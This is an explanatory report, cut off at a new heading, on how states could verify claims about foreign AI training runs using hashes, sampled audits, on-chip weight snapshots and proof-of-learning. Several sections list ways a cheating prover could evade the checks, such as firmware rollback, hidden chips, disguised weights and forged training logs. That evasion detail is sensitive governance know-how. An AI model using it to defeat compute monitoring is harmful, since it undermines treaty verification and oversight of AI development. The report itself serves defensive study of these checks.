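# Verifying claims about training runs on foreign clusters without exposing model secrets

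## What a state would have to prove about a training run, and to whom

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. It takes place on a cluster, a set of specialized chips wired together so that thousands of them can work on one problem. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that a model meant for public benefit and a model meant for crime need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. This makes it hard for a state to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit what each of them trains. Its satellites and spies may find the rival's data center and estimate how many chips it holds, but they will rarely reveal what those chips computed.

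Existing laws do not solve the problem of verification. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, but developers count the operations themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, notes that European, American and Chinese rules all include self-reporting, and that outside checks are still needed. Self-reporting may work reasonably well within one country, where a regulator can demand records and punish a company that falsified them, but a foreign government can do neither.

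### How a training run works

A language model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and an architecture, which is the fixed procedure a computer uses to combine those numbers with a piece of text and predict what comes next. Training starts with random weights, which predict nothing useful, and gradually improves them. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each step of the run then goes as follows.

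1. The cluster takes the next batch of text, some millions of tokens.
2. The chips run the model on the batch and measure how far its predictions missed the actual next tokens.
3. They compute the gradient: for every weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the error.
4. A rule known as the optimizer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Most optimizers also keep running averages of past gradients for each weight, and these averages make up the optimizer's state.

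The operator chooses the run's settings, including the batch size, the learning rate (how much each update shifts the weights) and its schedule, and the random seed. The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Shavit calls the settings (including the seed), the ordered data and the checkpoints together the training transcript. Anyone with the transcript can in principle repeat any stretch of the run by loading a checkpoint, feeding in the same batches, and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

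Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) includes figures that most developers keep private. The model is now old and far from the largest.

| Quantity | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion |
| Training text | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Total computation | 3.8 × 10^25 operations |
| Chips | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s |
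| Batch size | 4 million tokens at first, 16 million for most of the run |
| One copy of the weights | about 810 GB |
| Gradient steps | somewhat more than a million |
| Duration | about 67 days without interruptions |

The last three figures follow from the others, using two bytes per weight and the roughly 400 trillion operations per second Meta achieved per chip. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives a total computation of 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so no single chip could hold the model. For most of the run, Meta split each copy of the model across 128 chips and ran 128 copies in parallel on different parts of the batch, so each chip held a slice of about 6 GB.

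Real runs are less tidy than the four steps suggest. Meta changed the data mix during the run, adding non-English text, mathematics and newer web pages and cutting back data it had come to consider low quality. An honest declaration of the data mix on the first day would therefore have been false by the last. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, and 419 of those stops were unexpected. After the last gradient step, Meta produced the final model by averaging several late checkpoints and putting the result through six rounds of further training on instructions and human preferences. Meta could not have kept a complete record, because saving the weights after every step would have taken about 900 petabytes and the run's storage system held 240.

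Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or thirteen times the Llama figure. It also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10^27 operations, though few developers publish the numbers needed to confirm this.

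### The claims a rival would want checked

Proposed rules on AI vary widely, but most of them come down to a handful of factual claims about what a cluster did.

- That a run used the declared amount of computation and no more. Outsiders can at present only guess at this. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates the total from the model's benchmark scores, and when it tried the method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer could double a declared run and stay within the error.
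- That the training data included certain material or left it out. Shavit gives the example of code for exploiting security flaws. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention prohibited biological sequence data.
- That the developer used a certain method, or avoided it. A rule might cap the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs.
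- That the model which testers examined is the model which the run produced and which customers use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as a goal in its own right, since a test of dangerous capabilities means nothing if the developer can hand over a weaker sibling.
- That a cluster carried out no large training run at all, and only served finished models to users.

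Rules can also combine such claims. Shavit imagines a rule that a model trained with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on code must not score above a set limit on some benchmark.

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one, or that no team somewhere is working on it, takes a great deal of evidence of many kinds. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. It most affects the claim that a cluster only served models, but it also affects claims about training data. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They acknowledge that their methods could therefore support a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer can process a small forbidden portion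 with very little computation. This is a serious gap for a treaty that bans a narrow body of dangerous text.

Checking that a training run followed a technical rule cannot establish whether the rule serves its purpose. A model could still be unsafe even if a state proved that the run stayed below a set number of operations.

### What each side fears

The literature borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover owns the cluster and makes claims about what the cluster computed. The verifier wants those claims checked. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a rival government or a body that acts for several states. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both a prover and a verifier.

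Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Under this assumption, the verifier can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. It also doesn't need to catch every violation, as long as the chance of detection is high enough to deter cheating. The assumption fails for a state that has stopped caring how it looks, perhaps because it believes that a few more months of training will put it out of reach of any penalty. Against such a state, verification gives early warning at best. In other respects, the adversary is usually assumed to be highly capable. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced states to attempt evasion, and Shavit allows for government hackers who attack software, hardware and the supply chain.

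The prover fears theft, and it has a lot to lose:

- The weights are the finished product. All 810 GB of the Llama weights would fit on one ordinary disk, and once weights have leaked, Shavit notes, people can copy them undetectably.
- The training data may have taken years and large sums to collect, license and clean.
- The code, the architecture and the settings would show a competitor how to get the same result for less.
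- A cluster that serves models also holds its customers' questions and the answers they received, some of which may come from ministries or armed forces.

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and published its architecture, so a thief would gain little from that particular run, but it is a useful example of the sizes involved. Baker and colleagues regard declaring how a party uses its chips as more sensitive than declaring which chips it owns, because only the declaration of use contains models and algorithms. Armed forces might disagree, since an enemy could use the location of their chips to plan attacks.

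Political scientists who study arms control call the conflict between these two fears the transparency-security tradeoff. The evidence that would reassure the verifier is often evidence that the prover cannot safely hand over. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he worried they would learn how his security apparatus worked. They also note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system partly because inspectors would have had to look into the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology. The severity of the tradeoff varies with how sensitive the information is, how much the rival's intelligence services already know, and above all how much a method reveals beyond the bare fact of compliance. A method that revealed nothing else would avoid the tradeoff. Technical schemes for checking training runs are attempts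 to come close to this, and one can judge them by how much else they reveal.

### Declared and undeclared work

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task in two. The verifier must check that the cluster did the work the prover declared and that this work complies with the rules. It must also check that the prover did no undeclared work, whether on a known cluster or a hidden one. If both checks succeed, all of the prover's work is compliant. A prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be detected, so a perfect check on declared runs achieves little if nobody can tell what the same chips did on other days.

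Even a truthful and complete record of a declared training run would not reveal a second run on the cluster's other chips. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, and the Llama run used at most about 16,000 of them. Working at the same pace for the same 67 days, the remaining 8,000 could have carried out about 1.9 × 10^25 further operations, enough to train a second model well above the European threshold.

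The task is manageable because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical and finite. A verifier who knows how many chips a cluster has can add up the declared work and check whether any capacity is left over, an approach called compute accounting. Hidden clusters are a separate problem for chip registries, supply-chain controls and intelligence services.

### Fixing the record without showing it

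A verifier who is not allowed to see the prover's records can still use a cryptographic hash function to stop the prover from changing them later. This is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work back from a hash to the file.

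A prover can commit to a checkpoint by hashing it and sending the 32-byte hash, called a commitment, to the verifier. The verifier learns nothing about the weights from the hash, but if the prover must produce the checkpoint a year later, in a setting where both sides accept that it can be checked, only the original file will match. When the hidden item is easy to guess, such as a learning rate, a verifier could hash every plausible value and look for a match. To prevent this, the prover attaches a long random string to the item before hashing it and keeps the string secret until opening the commitment.

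Hashing every batch of a run separately would leave the verifier with more than a million hashes to store. A Merkle root combines them into a single hash.

1. The prover hashes each batch, which gives H1, H2, H3 and H4.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: H12 = H(H1, H2) and H34 = H(H3, H4).
3. It hashes these two together, R = H(H12, H34), and sends only R, the root, to the verifier.

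Later the verifier asks to check the third batch. The prover sends B3, H4 and H12. The verifier hashes B3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34, and compares the result with R. If they match, B3 is the batch the prover committed to in third place. The verifier sees only hashes of the other three batches, so their contents stay hidden. Each doubling of the number of batches adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for the million-odd batches of the Llama run would take about 21 hashes, less than 700 bytes.

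Commitments have two limits. First, a prover can commit to a false record. The root shows that the record has not changed since the prover sent it, but not whether the cluster ever trained on those batches. Second, if someone repeats a stretch of training and one weight differs in its last digit, the new checkpoint's hash will look nothing like the old one, even though the two models behave identically in practice.

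### How many records to audit

Checking all the records of a run would mean repeating the run, at a cost of another 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The alternative is to check a random sample, as a financial auditor does. Let f be the share of records that are false, and let the verifier pick n records at random. A single pick lands on a true record with probability 1 − f. All n picks land on true records with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

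1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, 300 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. That chance is the same whether the prover holds a hundred thousand records or a billion. If each record covers one gradient step of the Llama run, repeating 300 of them would take the full cluster about half an hour. Shavit uses the same reasoning to calculate how many chips inspectors would have to examine to reach the chance of detection that the verifier wants.

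The prover must commit to the records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. Otherwise it can repair just those records. The verifier must also pick unpredictably, so in a dispute between states the random numbers must come from a source that neither side controls.

Even then, the formula can overstate the chance of detection, because it assumes that an audit recognizes every false record it examines. If the audit works only half the time, the chance of detection in the same example drops from 95% to 78%. The prover also chooses f, so sampling is strong against fraud about quantities but weak against fraud about small, potent ingredients. Concealing a tenth of a run's computation requires falsifying many records, and about 30 audits will probably expose the fraud. But a prover who wants to hide one forbidden batch among a million may have to falsify only a single record, which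 300 audits would find about three times in ten thousand.

Honest records can also fail an audit, because hardware sometimes returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. This silent data corruption caused six of the stoppages in Meta's 54-day period. If one honest record in a thousand failed for such reasons, a verifier who checked 300 records per inspection would get at least one false alarm in about a quarter of inspections. A treaty would have to state how many failures the parties will tolerate before they call it cheating, and a covert adversary will try to keep its violations within that allowance.

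## Weight snapshots recorded by the chips

One way to catch a prover that commits to a false record is to have the chips periodically save snapshots of the weights they are training. In 2023, Shavit based the first full proposal for verifying training runs on this idea. The paper gives a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems, and does not claim that the design is ready for use. Many later papers borrow from it, including some that reject its assumption that a verifier can trust the chip.

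Each chip records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Every gradient step needs the latest weights, so at any point in a run the chips hold the result of all the training so far. Each chip's slice of the model is called a shard. In the Llama run, a 6 GB shard held about 3 billion weights.

### From the frozen chip to the inspection

In Shavit's design, the firmware of every monitored chip takes snapshots of the weights. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it underneath whatever program the owner runs.

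1. At a random moment it interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the weight shard to the ordinary processor beside the chip, which saves the copy on the prover's own disks.
3. It computes a hash of the shard.
4. It puts the hash out of the prover's reach. The hash can go into permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash with its private key and send it to a server that the verifier trusts, staying frozen until the server acknowledges it. On-chip memory suits a data center with no outside connection.
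5. The chip goes back to work.

The prover regularly reports these hashes to the verifier, each with a hashed transcript of the training run that it says produced the shard. The verifier then picks some of the prover's chips at random. Inspectors can visit the data center, or the prover can remove the disks from the servers that hold the chosen chips and ship the servers to a neutral site. A prover that does not want foreign inspectors on site will probably prefer shipping.

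The inspectors first compare the chip's serial number with the one they asked for, which shows that the prover still owns the chip. They then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. The prover must then account for each hash by supplying the shard and its training history inside a trusted cluster, where both sides can check that the history produces the shard.

The prover has to keep the shard as well as the history, because repeating the training would not give the same hash. The trusted cluster therefore checks that the stored shard matches the hash exactly, and that repeating the training gives a result close to the shard.

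Storing the snapshots would have been a minor burden for the Llama run. Shavit's calculations use an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. At that rate, 16,384 chips would take about 1,640 snapshots a day, filling about 10 terabytes a day and less than a petabyte over the whole run. The pauses matter more, since the other chips may have to wait while one is frozen. Some chip in the cluster would take a snapshot every 53 seconds, so one-second pauses would take up about 2% of the run's time, and pauses of a tenth of a second about 0.2%. Shavit expects provers to accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%.

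### Why one shard can identify a run

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. Even with only one bit kept from each, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, so two unrelated runs will not produce the same one by chance. The seed, the settings and the ordered data almost completely determine the result of training. Each update to a weight depends on the whole batch and on the rest of the model, so even a small shard depends on everything the run has processed. An inspector who holds the hash of one shard can therefore demand the history of the whole run, including the data, the settings and the full set of weights.

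It is harder to say whether a determined prover could construct a false history that ends at the same shard. Shavit calls it plausible that this would be very difficult, but leaves the proof to future work. The simplest lie would be that the shard was the random starting point and no training had taken place. If every run had to start from a public random-number generator and a short seed, the verifier could expose this lie by regenerating the starting weights.

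The prover could tell a subtler lie by inventing a different model around the true shard, since the inspector has only that shard. Shavit argues that this should be about as hard as faking a complete history, because the invented layers would need a believable training history and would have to pass exactly the right signals to the true shard. This argument is an intuition, and attackers have already beaten early methods for checking training histories.

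The snapshots must come at unpredictable times. If the prover knew that the firmware would take one at noon, it could load harmless weights just before and restore the real ones just after. Shavit's firmware therefore takes a snapshot with a tiny probability at every tick of the chip's clock. Shavit also considered having a trusted server order the snapshots, so that fewer would be needed. But the order would have to reach the chip through the prover's equipment, and the prover could delay it while swapping the weights.

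### How many chips to inspect

The verifier needs to find only one chip with a snapshot from the forbidden part of a run. Shavit's formula for the number of inspections is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−r·Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

where

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period;
- p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants;
- H is the number of operations above which a run counts as large;
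- a is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips the prover owns;
- r is the average number of snapshots per chip per day;
- Tm is the length of an inspection period in days, and also the longest the verifier is willing to wait after a run ends before catching it.

Performing H operations in T days takes at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing that number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The factor 1 − e^(−r·Tm) is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities is the chance that a single inspection finds evidence, and the rest of the reasoning is the same as for auditing records. The last factor, Tm/T, lowers the number because a long run spans several rounds of inspection.

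The table gives the inspections needed per year for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days, at 0.1 snapshots per chip per day. It assumes chips that perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the top speed of an H100. All rows except Llama's come from Shavit, who used projections for the two models marked with an asterisk. A dash means the chips could not finish the run within a year.

| Run to be caught | Operations | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
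|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B* | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | – | 200 | 20,100 |
| Chinchilla-1T* | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

For the Llama figure, suppose a prover with 100,000 chips spreads the run over a year. One chip performs 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs about 440,000 chip-days, or 1,205 chips (1.2% of the total) working all year. About 95% of these chips will have taken a snapshot in any 30 days, so each inspection has a 1.15% chance of finding evidence. Two hundred inspections, about 17 a month, give a 90% chance of finding evidence at least once.

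The calculation cautiously assumes that the cheater uses its chips perfectly. At the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved, the same run would take 2.5 times as many chip-days and leave 2.5 times as many snapshots, so about 80 inspections a year would be enough.

A prover gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each round of inspections is less likely to pick one of them, but there are more rounds. At worst, the chance of detection falls from 90% to about 87%, for runs that would otherwise have occupied up to a fifth of the prover's chips. Spreading the run over more chips for a shorter time does not help either, because the total number of snapshots stays the same, and Shavit proves that the chance of detection cannot fall. The verifier, by contrast, could cut the snapshots and the interruptions they cause to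 a tenth, which would raise the Llama figure to about 730 inspections a year, less than four times as many.

The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, H. Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, since the prover could have stopped there, and the verifier can't rely on finding one from just past the threshold. The run has to continue for another H operations to leave enough evidence. With H set at 3.8 × 10^25, 200 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run twice the size of Llama's. For the same chance of catching a run of Llama's size, the verifier must halve H and carry out about 400 inspections a year. Shavit suggests that runs exceeding the threshold by less than a factor of two may matter little, because models improve slowly as computation grows.

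Detection may also come up to a month after the run has ended, when the prover already has the model and can copy it. A verifier that wants to step in earlier can set H at a fraction of the real limit, but this requires proportionally more inspections.

Of the 200 chips inspected in a year, only two or three on average would hold a snapshot from the forbidden run. The prover knows which chips it used, so it could hide the evidence by falsely reporting those chips as destroyed when inspectors ask for them. Shavit proposes investigating a prover that loses a large number of chips, but nobody would notice the loss of two or three among 100,000. A treaty would probably have to count an inspection as failed if the prover can't produce a chip that inspectors chose.

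Several companies or states could also pool their chips, each contributing too few to be caught on its own. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as belonging to a single prover. The estimate for this regime assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days, with 90% probability, would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

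The figure of 1,000 chips is a guess and means inspecting about four per working day, including the search for tampering. The estimate also leaves out the work of accounting for the hashes. At three snapshots per chip in 30 days, the inspectors would bring back roughly 700,000 hashes a year, although many would belong to the same runs. The world's stock of chips has also grown, and has very likely passed 10 million. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023. The number of inspections needed is proportional to the world's computing power and inversely proportional to the threshold. If the parties cared only about runs above 10^27 operations, Shavit's 10 million chips would need about 2,300 inspections, which three people could carry out.

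### What each side has to trust

The verifier learns from the hash only that a certain chip held some data at some moment. Accounting for the hash is more sensitive because it requires the complete history of the run. The prover also has to keep such a history for every run, however small, that might have left a snapshot on an inspected chip. Without that history, the verifier cannot distinguish between a shard from a short experiment and a shard of a forbidden model.

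The verifier has to trust the firmware, which the prover would like to replace. A chip can refuse to start unless its firmware bears an approved digital signature, a feature known as secure boot. Chipmakers would then sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Shavit points out that Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But there are several ways around a signature:

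- The prover could reinstall an older version that the maker signed before logging existed. The chip therefore needs protection against going back to earlier versions.
- It could run the old firmware all year and update just before an inspection. The chip would have to report its firmware version remotely well before then, by a signed statement known as attestation.
- It could switch secure boot off, which the owners of many chips can do. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that only goes up and that records every clock tick the chip spends without the approved firmware.
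- It could find a flaw. Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia are among the companies whose versions of secure boot outsiders have defeated.

The design ultimately relies on physical inspection. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later examination. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty needs hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, but not hardware that is impossible to tamper with. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee that tampering by a highly capable state would even be visible, and wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously. If continuous monitoring is needed,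 inspecting a sample of a few hundred chips a year would no longer be enough, and the design would lose much of its efficiency.

It is harder to guard against the chipmaker, which designs the logging hardware and normally holds the key that signs the firmware. A chipmaker that colludes with the prover can build in a way to switch the logging off. Under an agreement between the United States and China, for example, Chinese inspectors in an American data center would mostly be reading logs written by American chips. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the chipmaker's key and having the verifier approve the firmware instead. That may alarm the prover just as much, because the firmware can read the weights in memory. The verifier could slip in a version that leaks them, so both sides would have to examine the code.

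They would also have to examine the silicon. Shavit recommends open designs for the part of the chip that holds its keys. Baker and colleagues describe taking sample chips apart layer by layer (a modern chip can have up to a hundred) and comparing microscope scans with the published design. This may miss some tampering. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The change left the layout intact, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

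Random sampling requires a complete list of chips. Shavit proposes an international register that tracks each chip from the factory to its current owner, and argues that this is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the necessary quality in 2023. A chip missing from the register would never be inspected, and nothing in the snapshot scheme would reveal it.

### Older chips, other work and hidden weights

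Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use in 2023, many without the security features the design requires, and the number has since grown to millions. Shavit suggests permanently attaching some of the chips that lack these features to an ordinary processor that has them and can manage the logging. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. As long as unmonitored chips remain in use, a prover can train on them without leaving any snapshots, so the scheme can only detect runs above a certain size. That minimum should fall relative to the largest runs as old chips wear out and fall behind newer ones.

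The same chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which have no weights to record. Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to tell such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for the time being. The verifier then has assurance only about the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored. This is a large concession for a treaty, because a prover would naturally put a forbidden run on the exempt chips. Chips that serve finished models to users are much easier to monitor, because the weights do not change and the prover can match each snapshot to a declared model.

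Even on a chip known to be training a model, the firmware has to find the weights. Different programs put them in different parts of memory, mixed with gradients, optimizer state and intermediate results. Shavit offers two solutions. The firmware could log the regions that the prover says contain weights, together with a copy of the program running on the chip, so the parties can later check the claim against the source code. Alternatively, a server trusted by the verifier could approve each program in advance, much as Apple approves applications for its phones. The second option is more intrusive, and the prover's engineers would need foreign approval as part of their daily work.

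Baker and colleagues keep the declaration of memory locations in their version, but they list verifying it as one of the main unsolved problems. A cheating prover can disguise the real weights, for example by encoding them in data that looks harmless. Baker and colleagues also describe a mixed-cluster attack, in which chips without the logging software work alongside compliant ones and exchange data that nobody records. The compliant chips could counter this by requiring a certificate from every chip they connect to.

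### What later designs kept, and what exists

No chip is publicly known to record its weights in this way. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance in April 2026 and classed Shavit's firmware logging as technically plausible but without working prototypes. The same review rated physical inspection as deployable now and a chip register as achievable in the near term. Some of the components for a logger are on the market. Nvidia's H100, for example, has keys built in at manufacture and starts only with signed firmware. But nobody appears to have combined such components into a logger and tested it on a training run.

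Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that on-chip weight logging would take one to five years to develop, and thought it worth trying even on existing chips. Ansari is less optimistic about how soon it could be widely used, citing an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into service. By that estimate, if chipmakers started now, a treaty could start relying on the logs sometime between 2032 and 2034.

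Later designs that still rely on hardware attached to the chip mostly aim for a fuller record. Baker and colleagues would have chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced each result, and store a count of the certificates so that the prover cannot delete one unnoticed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate guarantee processor next to each AI chip, which attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, including each shard of weights, showing how much computation went into it. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random starting weights and add them up to get the size of the run directly. The extra processor would have to handle all the data entering and leaving the chip, and Ansari notes that no published work has yet measured how much this would slow the chip down.

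Cankaya does not rely on trust in the AI chip, arguing that rival states are very unlikely ever to agree that a complex processor is free of sabotage. The approach keeps only Shavit's order of events, in which hashes first fix a record of the prover's activity and the verifier later chooses at random which hashes the prover must explain. The hashes come from devices on the network cables instead of the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a design for such a device and requires the prover to reproduce the exact data stream behind any hash the verifier picks.

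Cankaya's system keeps memory checks only as an optional extra. A verifier's device would request a random piece of the data a server is supposed to hold and time the response. A delay could reveal that the server had fetched the data from another machine, which takes about a microsecond or two longer than reading it locally. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data-center network.

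## Training logs checked by repeating parts of the run

A logged hash helps the verifier only if the verifier can check the training history that the prover offers to explain it. Repeating the whole run would check that history, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would spend as much on computation as all AI developers combined. Repeating a few short stretches of the run and comparing the results with the record takes less computation. Engineers call this re-execution.

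### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a procedure, designed mainly for disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model has a record of how its weights changed from start to finish. A thief who copied only the final weights would have to fabricate that record.

During the run, the prover

1. saves the weights every k steps;
2. notes for each step which data went into the batch, a hash of those data, and the settings;
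3. encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.

The verifier then

1. checks the starting weights, which must either look like random numbers of the declared kind or come from an earlier model with a proof of its own;
2. measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next, treating the weights as the coordinates of a point;
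3. picks, from each pass through the training data, the few intervals with the largest movement;
4. loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen interval, W(t), and repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings, which gives W′(t+k);
5. accepts the interval if the distance between W′(t+k) and the recorded W(t+k) is at most δ, a tolerance fixed beforehand.

Jia and colleagues check the largest weight changes because honest training moves the weights in small steps, so a faked log is likely to contain a large jump. Under a treaty, the verifier would also have to check some intervals chosen at random. Jia and colleagues also test whether the starting weights are random. In a poster on the same work, they report that random weights fail this test after fewer than ten gradient steps, so a half-trained model would not pass as a fresh start.

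The prover can withhold its training data until the verifier has chosen which intervals to repeat. If the run goes through its data only once, the verifier then needs to see only the data used in those intervals.

The method's security depends on how much computation it takes to forge a training history. Jia and colleagues argue that working backward from the final weights to a believable history takes at least as much computation as training, so a thief would save no computation by forging one instead of training a model honestly.

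### A prover who knows the true history

Unlike a thief, a state hiding a treaty violation really did train the model. Shavit calls the resulting problem "proof-of-training-transcript" and defines a protocol for it as a pair (R, V), where R specifies how the prover must train and report, and V is the verifier's checking procedure. The true transcript is T = {M, D, W}, where M is the settings (including the random seed), D is the ordered batches of data and W is the checkpoints. The run ends in the weights W(t).

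- V must accept an honest transcript almost always: Pr[V(T, W(t)) = accept] > 1 − δ1, with δ1 small.
- A spoofed transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} is one that differs substantially from the true one. Either d1(D, D′) ≥ δ3, where d1 counts the data points inserted or deleted, or d2(M, M′) ≥ δ4, where d2 measures the difference in settings.
- The protocol is J-efficient if V takes at most J time.
- It is F-hard if no algorithm A can take the true transcript and, in less than F time, turn it into a spoof with Pr[V(A(T), W(t)) = accept] > 1 − δ2.

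Under this definition, checking should be quick, honest provers should pass, and a substantial lie should take a very long time to prepare. The thresholds δ3 and δ4 allow small lies. A quickly made forgery may be accepted with probability at most 1 − δ2, so a treaty would need to set this value low. Choi and colleagues use a stricter definition for claims about training data, which requires the verifier to reject every computationally feasible forgery with high probability.

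The insider's advantage lies in the term A(T), because an insider starts from the true transcript, while an outsider must invent every step of the path. The insider can alter only the small part it wants to hide, so most of the segments that a verifier repeats will be genuine. The insider may also be willing to spend more than the original run cost. Shavit gives the example of a prover that pays double to break a rule unnoticed, so the high cost of forgery does not rule it out.

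Even a perfect protocol of this kind needs other evidence, such as weight snapshots, that W(t) came from the cluster in question.

Nobody has proved that any practical protocol meets Shavit's definition. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics and expect others to find ways around them.

### Why honest repetitions disagree

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition affects the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Training a large model involves an enormous number of these sums, spread over thousands of chips, and each small difference feeds into the next step.

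Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain why different types of chip add numbers in different orders. Chips with different numbers of computing units divide the same multiplication into different pieces. Their memories also differ in size and speed, which affects the order in which the pieces finish. With fixed seeds and deterministic settings, Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip. Across three types of Nvidia chip, runs of the same program on the same data drifted further apart as training went on.

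Using the same type of chip is often not enough to reproduce the original numbers. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its chips, warns that changing the number of chips, the way the model is split among them or the version of a software library can alter the numbers. This is a problem for a verifier that wants to repeat part of a 16,000-chip run on a much smaller cluster.

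The tolerance δ has to be large enough to allow for these differences, and any false record that falls within it will pass. Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. That is comparable to the effect of a single batch, so an interval in which the prover had swapped one batch could pass. The distance is also calculated over all the weights together, so a small but important change can pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss small weight changes that insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. Several groups have published forgeries that passed early versions of proof-of-learning.

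Shorter intervals between checkpoints help because they leave less time for differences to accumulate when an honest run is repeated. According to the poster by Jia and colleagues, the error in repeating a single step is close to zero. But shorter intervals require more checkpoints.

Finding the right tolerance, δ, can also take longer than the checks themselves. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether researchers trained their models as claimed, reports timings for a simple network of 300,000 weights. Retraining the network took 24.8 seconds and repeating ten segments of a submitted run took 0.38 seconds, but the whole verification took 51.6 seconds because it included a full-length reference run and the calibration of δ. A full-length reference run for a frontier model would be too expensive for any verifier, so the verifier would have to estimate δ from smaller models or short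 stretches of training, and the prover could dispute the estimate.

### Making the repetition exact

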